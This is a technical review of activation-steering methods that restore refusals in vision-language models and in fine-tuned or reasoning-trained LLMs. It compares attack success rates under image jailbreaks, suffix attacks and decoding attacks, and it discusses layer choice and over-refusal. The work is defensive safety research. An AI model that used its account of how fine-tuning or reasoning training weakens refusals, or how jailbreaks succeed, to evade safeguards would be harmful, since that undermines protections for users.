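Having several categories to choose from helps, but combining them adds at most about two points over using the highest-scoring one. Adapting the angle to the prompt matters about as much as having separate categories. That differs from the ARGUS result, perhaps because ARGUS first checks for an attack and then has to correct only one kind of behaviour.

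All of these models handle text only. On a VLM, CAM-Steer would compute its risk scores from a hidden state that the image has already shifted. If the image makes a harmful request look safe, the scores could be too low to trigger the edit. A developer would at least have to estimate the safe and unsafe averages from requests with images, or remove the image's shift before scoring.

### Predicting the vector with a small network

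The methods so far combine directions using a fixed formula. Learn to Steer (L2S), by Parekh and colleagues, instead trains a small two-layer network g to produce the whole vector. L2S computes the per-input vectors described in the previous section only for the training examples, and g is trained to reproduce each example's vector from c, a hidden state that summarises the input.

For a new input, the method computes c, obtains the vector g(c), and uses it to edit every generated token at one layer:

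h′ = h + αg(c)

The network g is trained on a dataset, but its output changes with the input. Using g also removes the need to know the right continuation in advance. In the POPE results given earlier, g kept most of the benefit of the per-input vectors.

A developer could train a similar network to predict CMRM's sample-level vector from the hidden state computed with the original image. That would avoid the two extra passes for each request. But the network would learn the shift from its training requests, so it could predict a poor vector for an unfamiliar attack, a weakness that direct measurement doesn't have.

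### Head-to-head comparisons

Wei and colleagues tested CMRM, ShiftDC and JRS-Rem on the same three VLMs, along with the two methods that do not edit hidden states. The table gives each method's ASRs on openly harmful MM-SafetyBench requests with pictures and written words, and two scores for the general ability of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | ShareGPT4V | InternVL-Chat-19B | MM-Vet | ScienceQA |
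|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 32.1 | 64.0 |
| AdaShield | 35.3 | 13.1 | 33.3 | 27.3 | 39.5 |
| ECSO | 23.1 | 17.3 | 28.3 | 30.1 | 57.8 |
| CMRM | 48.7 | 12.3 | 20.8 | 15.3 | 45.2 |
| ShiftDC | 45.7 | 16.6 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 64.1 |
| JRS-Rem | 11.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 31.6 | 64.0 |

ShiftDC is not clearly safer than CMRM. Its attack success rate (ASR) was slightly lower on LLaVA-1.5-7B but higher on the other two models. On HADES, LLaVA-1.5-7B still had an ASR of 72.9% with ShiftDC, hardly better than with CMRM. ShiftDC, which removes only one component of the shift, reduced usefulness far less than CMRM did. But it lowered the MME score by about 10%, whereas Zou and colleagues found no loss.

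ECSO and AdaShield also both beat ShiftDC on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which reverses Zou and colleagues' ranking. The tests differ in that the text here is openly harmful, a vote among three judges decides whether an attack succeeded, and ECSO runs on different requests.

JRS-Rem has the lowest ASR in every column, but its inventors ran the comparison. They also chose its threshold partly based on ASRs on HADES and accuracy on ScienceQA, two of the tests on which they report its success. The gap is probably too large for that choice alone to explain, but an independent group should repeat the test before a developer relies on JRS-Rem.

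*SafeSteer* (2025) steers within a subspace instead of along a single averaged vector. It reports an even lower average ASR of 5.9% for LLaVA-1.5, compared with 20.0% for Ding and colleagues' ETA. This result also comes from the method's own developers, and its average covers a different set of attacks.

Yin and colleagues compared published methods, none of them their own, but simplified them so much that the results are weak evidence about the originals. Their "ShiftDC-like" edit uses no captions. It subtracts the difference between the average shifts for jailbreak pictures and harmless pictures, scaled to the length of each prompt's own shift. Their comparison is better evidence about which dataset-level direction to use. Over 15 combinations of model and layer, this edit raised refusal rates by an average of 25.9 percentage points, compared with 21.9 for the average image shift and 17.1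 for a refusal direction taken from text. A random direction lowered refusal rates by 1.0 point. Telling the model to ignore the image raised them by 26.7 points.

The best choice depended on the model. The ShiftDC-like direction worked best on Qwen2-VL-2B, where it raised refusals by up to 68.8 points, but at one layer of Pixtral-12B it lowered them by 9.2 points. The average image shift was the best option for Pixtral without a measurable loss of general ability, and the instruction to ignore the image was best for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A developer who adds a per-input measurement still has to test the direction on the model in question, because measuring the shift precisely does not help if the edit removes the wrong part of it.

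## Which layers should be edited?

Published test results conflict. CMRM made LLaVA-1.5-7B safest when it edited all 32 layers of the backbone, but ShiftDC gave its worst result on the same model when it did so.

### CMRM and the full range

Liu and colleagues tried editing seven ranges of layers on VLSafe. They don't say which version of CMRM they used, but editing the full range gives ShareGPT4V the same 1.91% unsafe rate as the dataset-level edit in their main results. The table gives unsafe rates in per cent.

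| Layers edited | Number of layers | LLaVA-1.5-7B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.53 | 57.09 |
| 1 to 32 | 32 | 4.32 | 1.91 |
| 2 to 32 | 31 | 4.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 to 32 | 30 | 4.68 | 2.69 |
| 1 to 31 | 31 | 5.41 | 2.14 |
| 1 to 30 | 30 | 5.77 | 3.23 |
| 4 to 28 | 25 | 10.18 | 2.25 |
| 5 to 24 | 20 | 16.94 | 3.49 |

Editing only layers 5 to 24 achieves 97% of the full edit's reduction for ShareGPT4V and 78% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that editing every layer is essential is therefore too strong for ShareGPT4V.

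The lowest layers contribute very little. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, leaving out layers 1 and 2 adds 4 unsafe responses out of 1,110, and leaving out layers 31 and 32 adds 16. The two shortest ranges leave out layers from both ends, so their results can't separate the two effects, but the missing upper layers are more likely to be the cause of the extra unsafe responses.

The 4.32% for the full range also disagrees with the main results, which give 5.41% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Liu and colleagues probably divided the same 48 responses by two different totals, since 48 is 4.32% of 1,110, the full size of VLSafe, and 5.41% of the 888 test requests. All seven LLaVA percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 1,110. The main experiment could instead have left out the last layer, because the table gives 5.41% for layers 1 to 31, but different totals are a simpler explanation. If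 Liu and colleagues did use different totals, the LLaVA rates in the table are all about a fifth too low, but their order is right.

More seriously, Liu and colleagues report no usefulness scores for any of these ranges. Editing more layers might lower the unsafe rate partly by making the model evasive or confused, as the strongest edits did in the paper's example.

### ShiftDC and the middle layers

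Zou and colleagues varied the first edited layer, edited every layer from there to layer 32, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on MM-SafetyBench for LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. Both models had their highest ASR when the edit covered all 32 layers and their lowest when it started in the middle. Editing only the last ten layers also left the ASR high.

The two tests overlap less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues never started CMRM later than layer 5, and Zou and colleagues never stopped ShiftDC before layer 32, so these experiments don't show how CMRM would do on layers 12 to 32 or ShiftDC on layers 12 to 24. The results directly conflict only on the earliest layers, where editing makes ShiftDC worse and CMRM very slightly better. CMRM's improvement is a difference of four responses, which could easily be chance, so the harm to ShiftDC is the result that needs explaining.

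Zou and colleagues suggest that early layers represent concepts less linearly, which makes it hard to extract a meaningful safety direction there. This is plausible because the last input token is usually part of the chat template and starts out the same for every request. After a layer or two, its hidden state may carry little information about what the user asked. The average difference between safe and unsafe requests could then reflect how they are worded more than how dangerous they are. ShiftDC would still move the state along that direction to match the caption, and every later layer would compute from the altered state.

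CMRM doesn't need a safety direction. A meaningless image changes the hidden states at every layer, whether or not the layer represents danger. CMRM can therefore make an accurate edit at an early layer, where a ShiftDC edit is close to arbitrary. This would explain why the two results differ, but neither group tested it by running both methods over the same layers.

The two groups also used different benchmarks and ways of counting unsafe responses. The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because both groups tested LLaVA-1.5-7B.

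### How edits at several layers add up

CMRM's stored vectors can remove the same shift more than once, while attention to the unedited image tokens can bring part of it back.

A two-layer model shows both effects. Suppose the image shifts the last token's state by 3 along some axis in layer 1. Layer 2 passes on the shift it receives and, because it also attends to the image tokens, adds 1 more. Without an edit, the shift is 3 after layer 1 and 4 after layer 2, so the stored corrections are −3 and −4.

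| Edit | Shift after layer 1 | Shift after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| Layer 1 only | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 only | 3 | 0 |
| Both layers, stored corrections | 0 | −3 |
| Both layers, second correction measured after the first edit | 0 | 0 |

Editing only layer 1 lets some of the shift return. Editing both layers with the stored corrections overshoots by 3, because the second correction removes 4 when a shift of only 1 remains. Remeasuring the second correction with the first edit switched on gives −1, which removes the remaining shift exactly.

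With 32 layers, the edits could overshoot by a lot. If every layer added 1 to the shift it received and passed on the total, the final shift would be 32, but the stored corrections would run from −1 to −32 and add up to −528. Real edits can't be adding up like this, because LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about two points on ScienceQA in Liu and colleagues' test. Later layers may dampen the edits, or the vectors may be much shorter than the shifts.

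The second possibility could also explain why CMRM needs so many layers. If its principal components keep their length of 1, subtracting one at every layer of the 32-layer example removes the whole shift of 32, while editing only layers 5 to 24 leaves a shift of 12. LLaVA's unsafe rates do generally rise as fewer layers are edited. Editing all the layers might therefore work best simply because it is the strongest edit, and a larger α on fewer layers might work just as well. ShareGPT4V doesn't fit this pattern, since it was safer with 25 edited layers than with 30. Liu and colleagues don't report adjusting α for each range, so the number of layers and the total strength of the edit changed together.

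ShiftDC appears to measure only the remaining shift at each layer, so editing more layers wouldn't necessarily strengthen the correction. This may be another reason the two methods respond differently to extra layers.

Editing only the last layer leaves no shift in the two-layer example, but by then a model has already done most of its computation. Tokens in the response also attend to the last input token at every layer, and an edit made after layer 32 comes too late to affect this, so it can directly change only the first token of the response. This is a likely reason why ShiftDC did poorly on the last ten layers alone. The first token still matters, because a response that opens with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal. This may be why leaving out layer 32 gave CMRM 12 more unsafe responses.

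Researchers could test how much the returning shift matters by editing layers 5 to 24 and stopping the last token from attending to the image tokens in layers 25 to 32. If the shift comes back through attention, the unsafe rate should fall.

### Where does refusal arise?

If refusal depends on a few layers, an edit should take effect before or at those layers. The search by Xu and colleagues for such layers relied on the relative rise in each word's probability from one layer to the next:

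Dⱼ(x) = log (Pⱼ(x) / Pⱼ₋₁(x))

Here Pⱼ(x) is the probability of word x at layer j, and the refusal layer is the first layer where an apology word has the largest D. If "sorry" rises from 0.1% to 2%, it has a larger D than a word that rises from 20% to 30%, because its probability has grown twentyfold.

The layers varied between requests and between the three VLMs, so Xu and colleagues report a range for each model. Hiding the toxic words at layers within that range reduced refusals most, which is better evidence that these layers matter than the word probabilities alone. However, they had instructed the models to reply "Sorry but I cannot" to toxic input, so the layers they found may be partly where a model follows that instruction. A refusal that comes from safety training alone might start in other layers.

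Adding the caption's average state to the image tokens worked, which also suggests editing the image tokens instead of the last token. This edit changes the information that reaches the last token, so it addresses the source of the returning shift, but it also changes the model's main representation of the image.

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also tests layer ranges, in models that write by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. Steering layers 1 to 8 or 1 to 16 hardly changed the refusal rate. Steering layers 9 to 24 gave most of the effect of steering all 32, and steering layers 25 to 32 gave much less. The importance of the middle layers agrees with ShiftDC's results, but including the early layers did no obvious harm. These models work differently from the VLMs in this literature, so the layer numbers may not carry over.

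The best layers also depend on how developers trained the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using either example responses, examples that included reasoning about whether the request was safe, or pairs of preferred and rejected responses. At each layer, they measured the difference between the mean states of harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the average length of the states.

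After training on plain examples or on preferences, this difference peaked at layers 22 to 27 in Llama and 22 to 30 in Qwen. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually in both models without a sharp peak. In Gemma, the difference grew largest in the late layers after preference training. A layer chosen for one version of a model may therefore be a poor choice for another version with the same architecture.

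### Layers that show a difference may not control it

Nguyen and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another and measures how much the model's tendency to refuse changes. The effects were largest in late layers in all three models, but those layers were not the best place to edit.

For Gemma and Qwen, the team steered towards refusal at two sets of five layers: those with the largest differences between harmful and harmless prompts, and those with the largest patching effects. The table gives the fall in ASR, in percentage points, on 250 jailbreak prompts.

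| Model and training | Layers with the largest differences | Layers with the largest patching effects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, examples with reasoning | 18.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, plain examples | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain examples | 28.2 | 10.8 |

The middle row is weak evidence because its gap is only about nine prompts, but the other two gaps are much larger. Part of the advantage may come from the strength of the edit, since hidden states tend to have larger norms in later layers, so a vector of the same norm changes them proportionally less. Patching replaces the whole hidden state, so a layer can have a large effect in that test but respond weakly to a shift along one direction.

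Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed stable during steering. Qwen's stayed fairly stable when the team edited the layers with the largest patching effects, but collapsed when they edited the layers where edits had improved safety most. Choosing layers by safety alone, the only measure Liu and colleagues report in their comparison, would have selected the layers that made Qwen's accuracy collapse.

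A probe's accuracy is no better a guide to which layers to edit. In their experiments for ARGUS, the defence against prompt injection, Lu and colleagues trained probes that were nearly 100% accurate at most layers, but steering had a strong effect only in layers 8 to 18.

*Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in the layers that process the image before the backbone receives it. Safe and unsafe inputs separated clearly at layers 18 to 20, but steering there left the refusal rate near its initial 84%. Steering at layers 7 to 10 moved it to between 6% and 96%, depending on the strength and sign. Editing only a few of the image tokens had much less effect than editing all of them. These layer numbers can't be used to choose backbone layers, but the result is another reason to test edits directly.

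### Choosing layers on held-out data

Lu and colleagues offer a useful model for choosing layers. They trained their probes on one set of injected instructions, then chose the layers and edit strength on 1,000 examples with different instructions and trigger phrases. Among the settings that reduced the attacker's success to zero, they chose the one that best preserved accuracy on the user's own instructions. They then tested the result on a third kind of attack.

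The best layers and strength depended on the type of input, even within one model. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the method picked layer 13 with a strength of 25 for images, and layers 12 to 15 with a strength of 15 for video.

For refusals, the rule needs an explicit limit on lost usefulness, because a model can reach an unsafe rate of zero by refusing everything. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the data into three parts, for estimating the vectors, choosing the layers and running the final test. Include harmful text, harmful pictures, ordinary questions about images, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Use different sources for the three parts where possible.
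2. Before looking at any results, decide how much accuracy the model may lose and how far over-refusal may rise.
3. Edit one layer at a time, or small blocks, and record which ones change the responses.
4. Test longer ranges around those layers, along with the full range. Drop lower and upper layers separately, so that the results show which end matters.
5. For each range, measure the vectors with the earlier edits switched on, and choose the strength afresh.
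6. Discard every setting that exceeds the limits, and choose the one with the lowest unsafe rate from the rest. Run it once on the final test data.

Step 5 can be done without extra passes. The software can run all the anchor requests through layer 1 together, compute and apply the correction, and then move on to layer 2. The main drawback is the memory needed to hold all the requests at once.

Suppose the selection data gave these invented results, in per cent:

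| Layers edited | Unsafe rate | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 2 | 68 |
| 1 to 32 | 4 | 9 | 61 |
| 12 to 32 | 6 | 3 | 67 |
| 12 to 24 | 15 | 2 | 68 |

If the developer allows a loss of two points on each measure of usefulness, layers 12 to 32 are the best choice. Editing the full range of layers gives the lowest unsafe rate, but the model then refuses more than four times as many harmless requests as the unedited model.

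Small differences in unsafe rate shouldn't decide which layers to edit. With 888 requests and an unsafe rate near 5%, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between CMRM's full range and the ranges that leave out one layer. Results can also change between runs. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. If several ranges perform about equally well, the shortest is a sensible choice because it leaves fewer opportunities for repeated correction.

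## Can the same edits restore safety lost through fine-tuning or reasoning training?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary datasets and tested them on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The original model gave harmful responses to 0.2% of the requests, compared with 0.8% for a copy trained to classify news articles and 85.6% for a copy trained on OpenHermes, a collection of general instructions.

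Researchers can remove an image from the input and run the same model on the text alone to get a hidden state for comparison. Fine-tuning changes the weights that process every request, so changing the request can't reveal what the hidden state would have been without fine-tuning. Researchers need another source of comparison, such as the original model, another safety-trained model or a correction learned from many fine-tuned models.

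### The shift between two models

With the original model as the reference, the shift for a request x is

s(x) = h_ft(x) − h_orig(x)

where h_ft is the fine-tuned model's hidden state and h_orig is the original's, at the same layer and token. The edit that removes it is

h′ = h_ft(x) − αs(x)

The subtraction is meaningful only if each entry of the vector plays the same role in both models. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights and usually changes them little, so the entries mostly keep their roles. Models trained separately don't share these roles, which is why the image shifts of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were almost perpendicular. Both models must also process the same tokens, including the chat template, which fine-tuning sometimes replaces.

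At α = 1, the edit restores the original model's hidden state, h_orig, so it removes what the model learned from fine-tuning along with the damage to safety. CMRM uses a blank image to separate an image's content from its effect on safety, but fine-tuning has no obvious equivalent.

A sample-level edit also requires running the original model on every request. A developer who can afford that has a simpler option, which is to let the original model decide whether to refuse and pass everything else to the fine-tuned one. A dataset-level vector needs the original model only once, but it has a different weakness. Suppose a developer estimates the shift from harmful requests and subtracts it from every state:

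| Request | Original state | Fine-tuned state | Shift | State after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (5, 5) | (3, 4) | (−2, −1) | (5, 5) |
| Harmless | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (4, 3) |

The original states are the averages from the first section's example, so the refusal direction is again (3, 4). Along this direction, fine-tuning lowers the harmful request's score from 7.0 to 5.0 and raises the harmless request's score from 2.0 to 2.8. The edit adds 2.0 to both scores. This restores the harmful request to 7.0 but raises the harmless one to 4.8, which is more than halfway from its original score to the harmful request's. The gap between them stays at 2.2 because, as with images, adding a single vector to both requests can't widen it.

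Fine-tuning probably shifts hidden states differently for different requests. If a weight matrix changes from W_orig to W_ft, its output for an input x changes by (W_ft − W_orig)x, which depends on x. *Personality Vector* (2025) compares the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with those of copies fine-tuned to have particular personalities. The states grew less similar with depth on personality questions but hardly differed on maths problems. Shifts that affect refusal may behave differently, but if they also vary this much between requests, a stored vector would be wrong for many of them.

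A limited search found no experiment that restores refusals by subtracting this shift, and none that compares dataset-level with per-input estimates of it. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) do something similar with weights, adding a "safety vector" to those of a fine-tuned model. This lowered a measure of harmfulness from 18.6% to 5.1% after fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. A change to the weights affects each input differently, so it avoids the problem in the table.

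### Whose refusal direction should the edit use?

Most methods for fine-tuned models add a refusal or safety direction instead of subtracting a shift. InferAligner takes this direction from a safety-trained relative of the model it edits. SafetyLock, introduced in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), takes it from the model as it was before fine-tuning. SafetyLock selects the attention heads whose probes best distinguish safe from unsafe responses (24 heads in Llama-3-8B) and averages the difference between safe and unsafe activations at each one. It then adds these average differences to any model fine-tuned from the same original.

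Zhu and colleagues report that the attack success rate (ASR) of fine-tuned models fell from 54.24% to 0.03%, while the share of ordinary requests answered fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. They attribute this to safety directions that persist after fine-tuning, though their supporting plots cover only one attention head. A direction can also stay the same while the hidden states move, because any shift common to safe and unsafe responses cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

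Directions taken from even earlier versions of a model may also be usable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for personality traits taken from early pretraining checkpoints still steer the finished chat model. But a model with no safety training may not have a useful direction for refusal.

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared three choices of reference on a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat: the original model's refusal direction, the fine-tuned model's own, and the difference between the two. The table gives ASRs in per cent for edits at the layer where they found the fine-tuned model's direction. The suffix attack appends an optimised string of characters to the request, and the decoding attack changes how the model picks its next token.

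| Direction | Suffix attack | Plain requests | Decoding attack, with chat template | Decoding attack, no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 18.4 |
| Original model's | 4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Fine-tuned model's | 25 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned minus original | 4 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 13.6 |

The last row is the nearest published relative of a fine-tuning shift. If both directions come from the same layer and token, their difference equals the average shift of harmful requests minus that of harmless ones. In the earlier example, (1, 2) − (3, 4) = (−2, −2), which is also (−2, −1) − (0, 1). In the experiment, however, the two directions came from different layers and tokens, and the edit didn't subtract anything. It changed a weight matrix so that the matrix's output h became

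h′ = h + α(r · h)r

which strengthens whatever the output already contains along the direction r.

The original model's direction did best overall, but the result comes from one model, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the original's direction came from the last input token and the fine-tuned model's came from four tokens earlier. The choice of token may matter as much as the choice of model. If the researchers kept the directions' natural lengths, the edits also differed in strength, because the amplification grows with the squared length of r.

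Chhabra and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless requests were harder to separate in the fine-tuned model than in the original, along every direction they tried. Multiplying a state's component along r can restore the separation because it moves states with large components further than states with small ones. Subtracting a constant vector can't, since it moves every state by the same amount. Multiplying only works if some of the signal survives fine-tuning, and here the edited layer's output along each direction was still about three quarters as large as in the original model.

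Their full method, SPECTRA, amplifies only the part of each matrix's output that is most active on harmful requests. It cut the suffix attack's success rate from 66% to 1% on a finance version of Gemma-2-9B, but only from 62% to 47% on a finance version of Llama 2. Across five models, SPECTRA changed false refusals by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. Plain activation addition raised them by an average of 94 points, so the models refused almost everything and the strength must have been far too high. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that adding a fixed vector at a few attention heads needn't raise false refusals nearly as much.

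### HyperSafe: a safety network for each fine-tuned model

HyperSafe replaces the reference model with a correction learned from many fine-tuned copies of the same original model. A small side network reads the hidden states, without editing them, to classify whether a request is harmful, and requests classified as harmful get a refusal.

To set it up for a newly fine-tuned model, a developer does the following:

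1. Run 50 calibration prompts from the model's own domain, such as medical questions for a medical model.
2. At each layer, average the hidden states after the final token. Aliev and colleagues call these averages the model's activation fingerprint.
3. Split each average into a direction of length 1 and the logarithm of its length, and feed both to a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network.
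4. Load the weights it produces into the side network and attach that to the fine-tuned model.

The side network has 12 layers and adds 3% to 4% to the model's parameters. Each side layer mixes a compressed copy of the main model's hidden states with the previous side layer's output. At the end, the network averages over the tokens and produces a score between 0 and 1. Requests that score above 0.5 get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest exactly as it would alone.

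Generating a side network takes less than a minute and requires no safety data, but the hypernetwork that generates it needs considerable training first. For each original model, Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned copies on 18 datasets. They then trained a side network for every copy, using about 7,000 harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset and harmless prompts from the copy's own domain. Finally, they trained the hypernetwork, which has about 230 million parameters, to turn each copy's fingerprint into a working side network. A developer who switches to a different original model has to repeat all of these steps.

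They repeated the procedure three times with different datasets held out, which gave 12 test copies of each original. The table shows percentages averaged over those copies. HEx-PHI is another set of harmful requests.

| Model and test | Original | Fine-tuned | With HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, BeaverTails harmful | 4.0 | 22.4 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, AdvBench harmful | 0.2 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
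| LLaMA-3-8B, HEx-PHI harmful | 4.0 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, task accuracy | 47.7 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, BeaverTails harmful | 3.6 | 19.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, AdvBench harmful | 0.6 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, HEx-PHI harmful | 4.7 | 30.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, task accuracy | 53.4 | 73.0 | 72.8 |

The paper's claim that harmful response rates fell from 19–31% to below 1% refers to these averages. With HyperSafe, no single copy had a harmful response rate above 0.7%. Average task accuracy changed by no more than one point, but two LLaMA copies lost more. One fell from 94.1% to 90.6% on news classification, and the other fell from 37.8% to 34.4% on Dolly, an instruction dataset.

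The protected models gave fewer harmful responses than the originals, so HyperSafe acts as a new filter rather than restoring the old behaviour. It is unclear how often it refuses harmless requests, because the harmless prompts were ordinary tasks such as trivia and maths, which look nothing like the harmful ones. Aliev and colleagues report no test with harmless requests that sound dangerous. The filter can block too much, since average accuracy on four datasets fell from 61.6% to 48.9% when they left out the part of the training that checks it on harmless prompts.

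It's also unclear how much the fingerprint contributes. It is an average state with nothing subtracted, and each domain has its own calibration prompts, so it reflects the topic of the prompts as well as the effect of the fine-tuning. Without domain-specific prompts, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points and the harmful rate rose to just 0.3%. A side network generated for one copy also worked unchanged on another copy that had been fully fine-tuned on the same data. A single side network, trained once on all 18 datasets, might therefore do nearly as well. The paper doesn't make this comparison, which would be this setting's version of the dataset-level question.

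Its results are relevant to editing because the information needed to recognise harm seems to survive fine-tuning. The side network separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, using the hidden states of models that had answered many of the harmful ones.

### Steering with a model from another family

Developers often have a specialised model but no access to the version from before its fine-tuning. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, take the direction from an unrelated safety-trained model instead. Their method, CREST, translates between the two models' hidden states by running 100 prompts through both and fitting a matrix W that turns the safety-trained model's states into the specialised model's. For instance, if the two models' states differed only in having their first two entries swapped, W would turn the direction (3, 1) into (1, 3).

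For each request, CREST then works as follows:

1. The specialised model writes a short opening without any edit, 15 tokens in the code and maths tests and one in the medical test.
2. The software compares the resulting hidden state with a stored direction that separates safe openings from unsafe ones. If the opening looks safe, the model carries on unedited.
3. Otherwise, the guidance model processes the request with a safety instruction in front of it, and separately processes the opening. Subtracting the second state from the first and scaling the result to length 1 gives d.
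4. For the next 50 tokens, the software edits one layer of the specialised model:

h′ = h + αρWd

Here ρ is the average length of the hidden states at that layer, and α grows with how unsafe the opening looked. CREST also combines the sample-level and dataset-level approaches, since the vector d is specific to the request while W and the detection direction come from a dataset.

The translation is rough because states in Llama-3.1-8B, the guidance model, have 4,096 numbers, so 100 prompts leave most of W undetermined. The usual least-squares solution drops any part of d that the states for those prompts don't cover. The method also edits the layer where the safe and unsafe averages are furthest apart in the guidance model, which favours late layers because all states there have larger norms.

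The gains were small. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of insecure code fell from 18% to 14%, a difference of about 14 of the 351 prompts. The paper also describes this as a 22.2% reduction. For Mathstral-7B, a maths model, the share of safe responses rose from 92% to 96%. MedGemma, a medical model, stayed at 99%. Scores on ordinary coding, maths and medical questions changed by at most one point, and responses took 1.3 times as long.

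The improvement in code also depends on the settings. With an opening of 5 or 25 tokens instead of 15, the share of insecure code was 16%, and with a lower maximum strength it was 17%. With Gemma-2-9B as the guidance model, the maths model was slightly less safe than with no edit. Gan and colleagues don't report how safe the three models were before their specialised training, so we can't tell how much of the lost safety CREST recovers. They also don't compare d with a fixed direction passed through the same matrix, so we can't tell whether computing d afresh for each request helps.

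### Early tokens in reasoning models

Training a model to reason at length can also weaken its refusals. Developers typically do this with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and the model learns to write out intermediate steps before answering. On HADES, attacks succeeded 69.07% of the time against the vision-language model R1-Onevision, compared with 19.13% against its base model, Qwen2.5-VL.

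Here the original model is available, but the shift is hard to measure beyond the last input token because the two models write different reasoning. To compare them on the same tokens, a developer would have to feed the reasoning model's text to the original model.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, avoid the problem with SafeThink, a method that adds text instead of editing hidden states. A separate safety model scores each reasoning step as the VLM writes it. If a step scores too low, SafeThink discards it, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the VLM write the step again.

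This lowered R1-Onevision's ASR on HADES from 69.07% to 5.65%. Across five reasoning models, the average ASR on another benchmark fell from 44.01% to 5.30%, while accuracy on visual maths problems barely changed, from 63.51% to 63.46%. Allowing the phrase only in the first one to three steps of the response lowered the ASR nearly as much as allowing it in later steps too.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that reasoning training leaves a model capable of safe behaviour but makes that behaviour unlikely. To test this, they sampled up to 20 versions of the next step without the phrase and kept the safest. Even the safest version usually fell short of the safety threshold, whereas two samples were enough to reach it with the phrase. The model could therefore reason safely without any change to its weights.

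That is weaker evidence that safety training survived than it may appear, because a model that had lost all its safety training might still follow the instruction "Wait, think safely". The mention of safety matters, since "Wait, think again" had little effect. The separate safety model also determines when the VLM needs the reminder. The ASR of 5.65% is well below the 19.13% of the model before reasoning training, so some of the improvement must go beyond restoring lost safety. The researchers chose the phrase using samples from the same four benchmarks they report results on, which may inflate the scores somewhat.

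The inserted phrase changes hidden states, since every later token can attend to it. Researchers could record the states with and without the phrase, subtract the second set from the first, and add the difference in runs where the phrase is absent. If refusals returned, an activation edit could replace the phrase in reasoning models. Researchers could then average the difference over many requests and test whether that one stored vector is enough.

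## Does a lower unsafe rate mean that safety has been restored?

A lower unsafe rate shows only that fewer harmful requests got a harmful response. The edited model may have identified the requests as harmful and refused them, given evasive answers, or stopped working properly. All three can produce the same score, but they have very different consequences for people who ask harmless questions.

### Refusing, dodging and malfunctioning

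Liu and colleagues print four replies that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave under different CMRM edits, all to the request about hurting people with skis. Without an edit, the model explained how to do it.

| Edit | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-level, α = 0.7 | Hurting others is not appropriate; ski responsibly and consider lessons | Reasoned refusal |
| Dataset-level, α = 1.0 | General advice on skiing safely | Harmless but evasive |
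| Sample-level, α = 1.0 | "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean." | Evasive or confused |
| Dataset-level, α = 2.0 | "I am not sure about something" | Loss of function |

None of these replies would help anyone hurt a skier, so a judge looking for harmful content would rate them all safe. The apology at α = 1.0 is the most troubling, because that strength should remove the image's shift exactly and leave the model about as capable as it is on text. Instead, the model seems to have failed to interpret a plain question.

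Confusion of this kind can't be common on ordinary questions. The sample-level edit lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on LLaVA-Bench-COCO by only 1.9 points, and the drop would have been much larger if many replies looked like that apology. But the edit might confuse the model mainly on harmful requests. About 860 of the 888 responses on VLSafe were safe with the edit, and Liu and colleagues don't say how many of those were real refusals.

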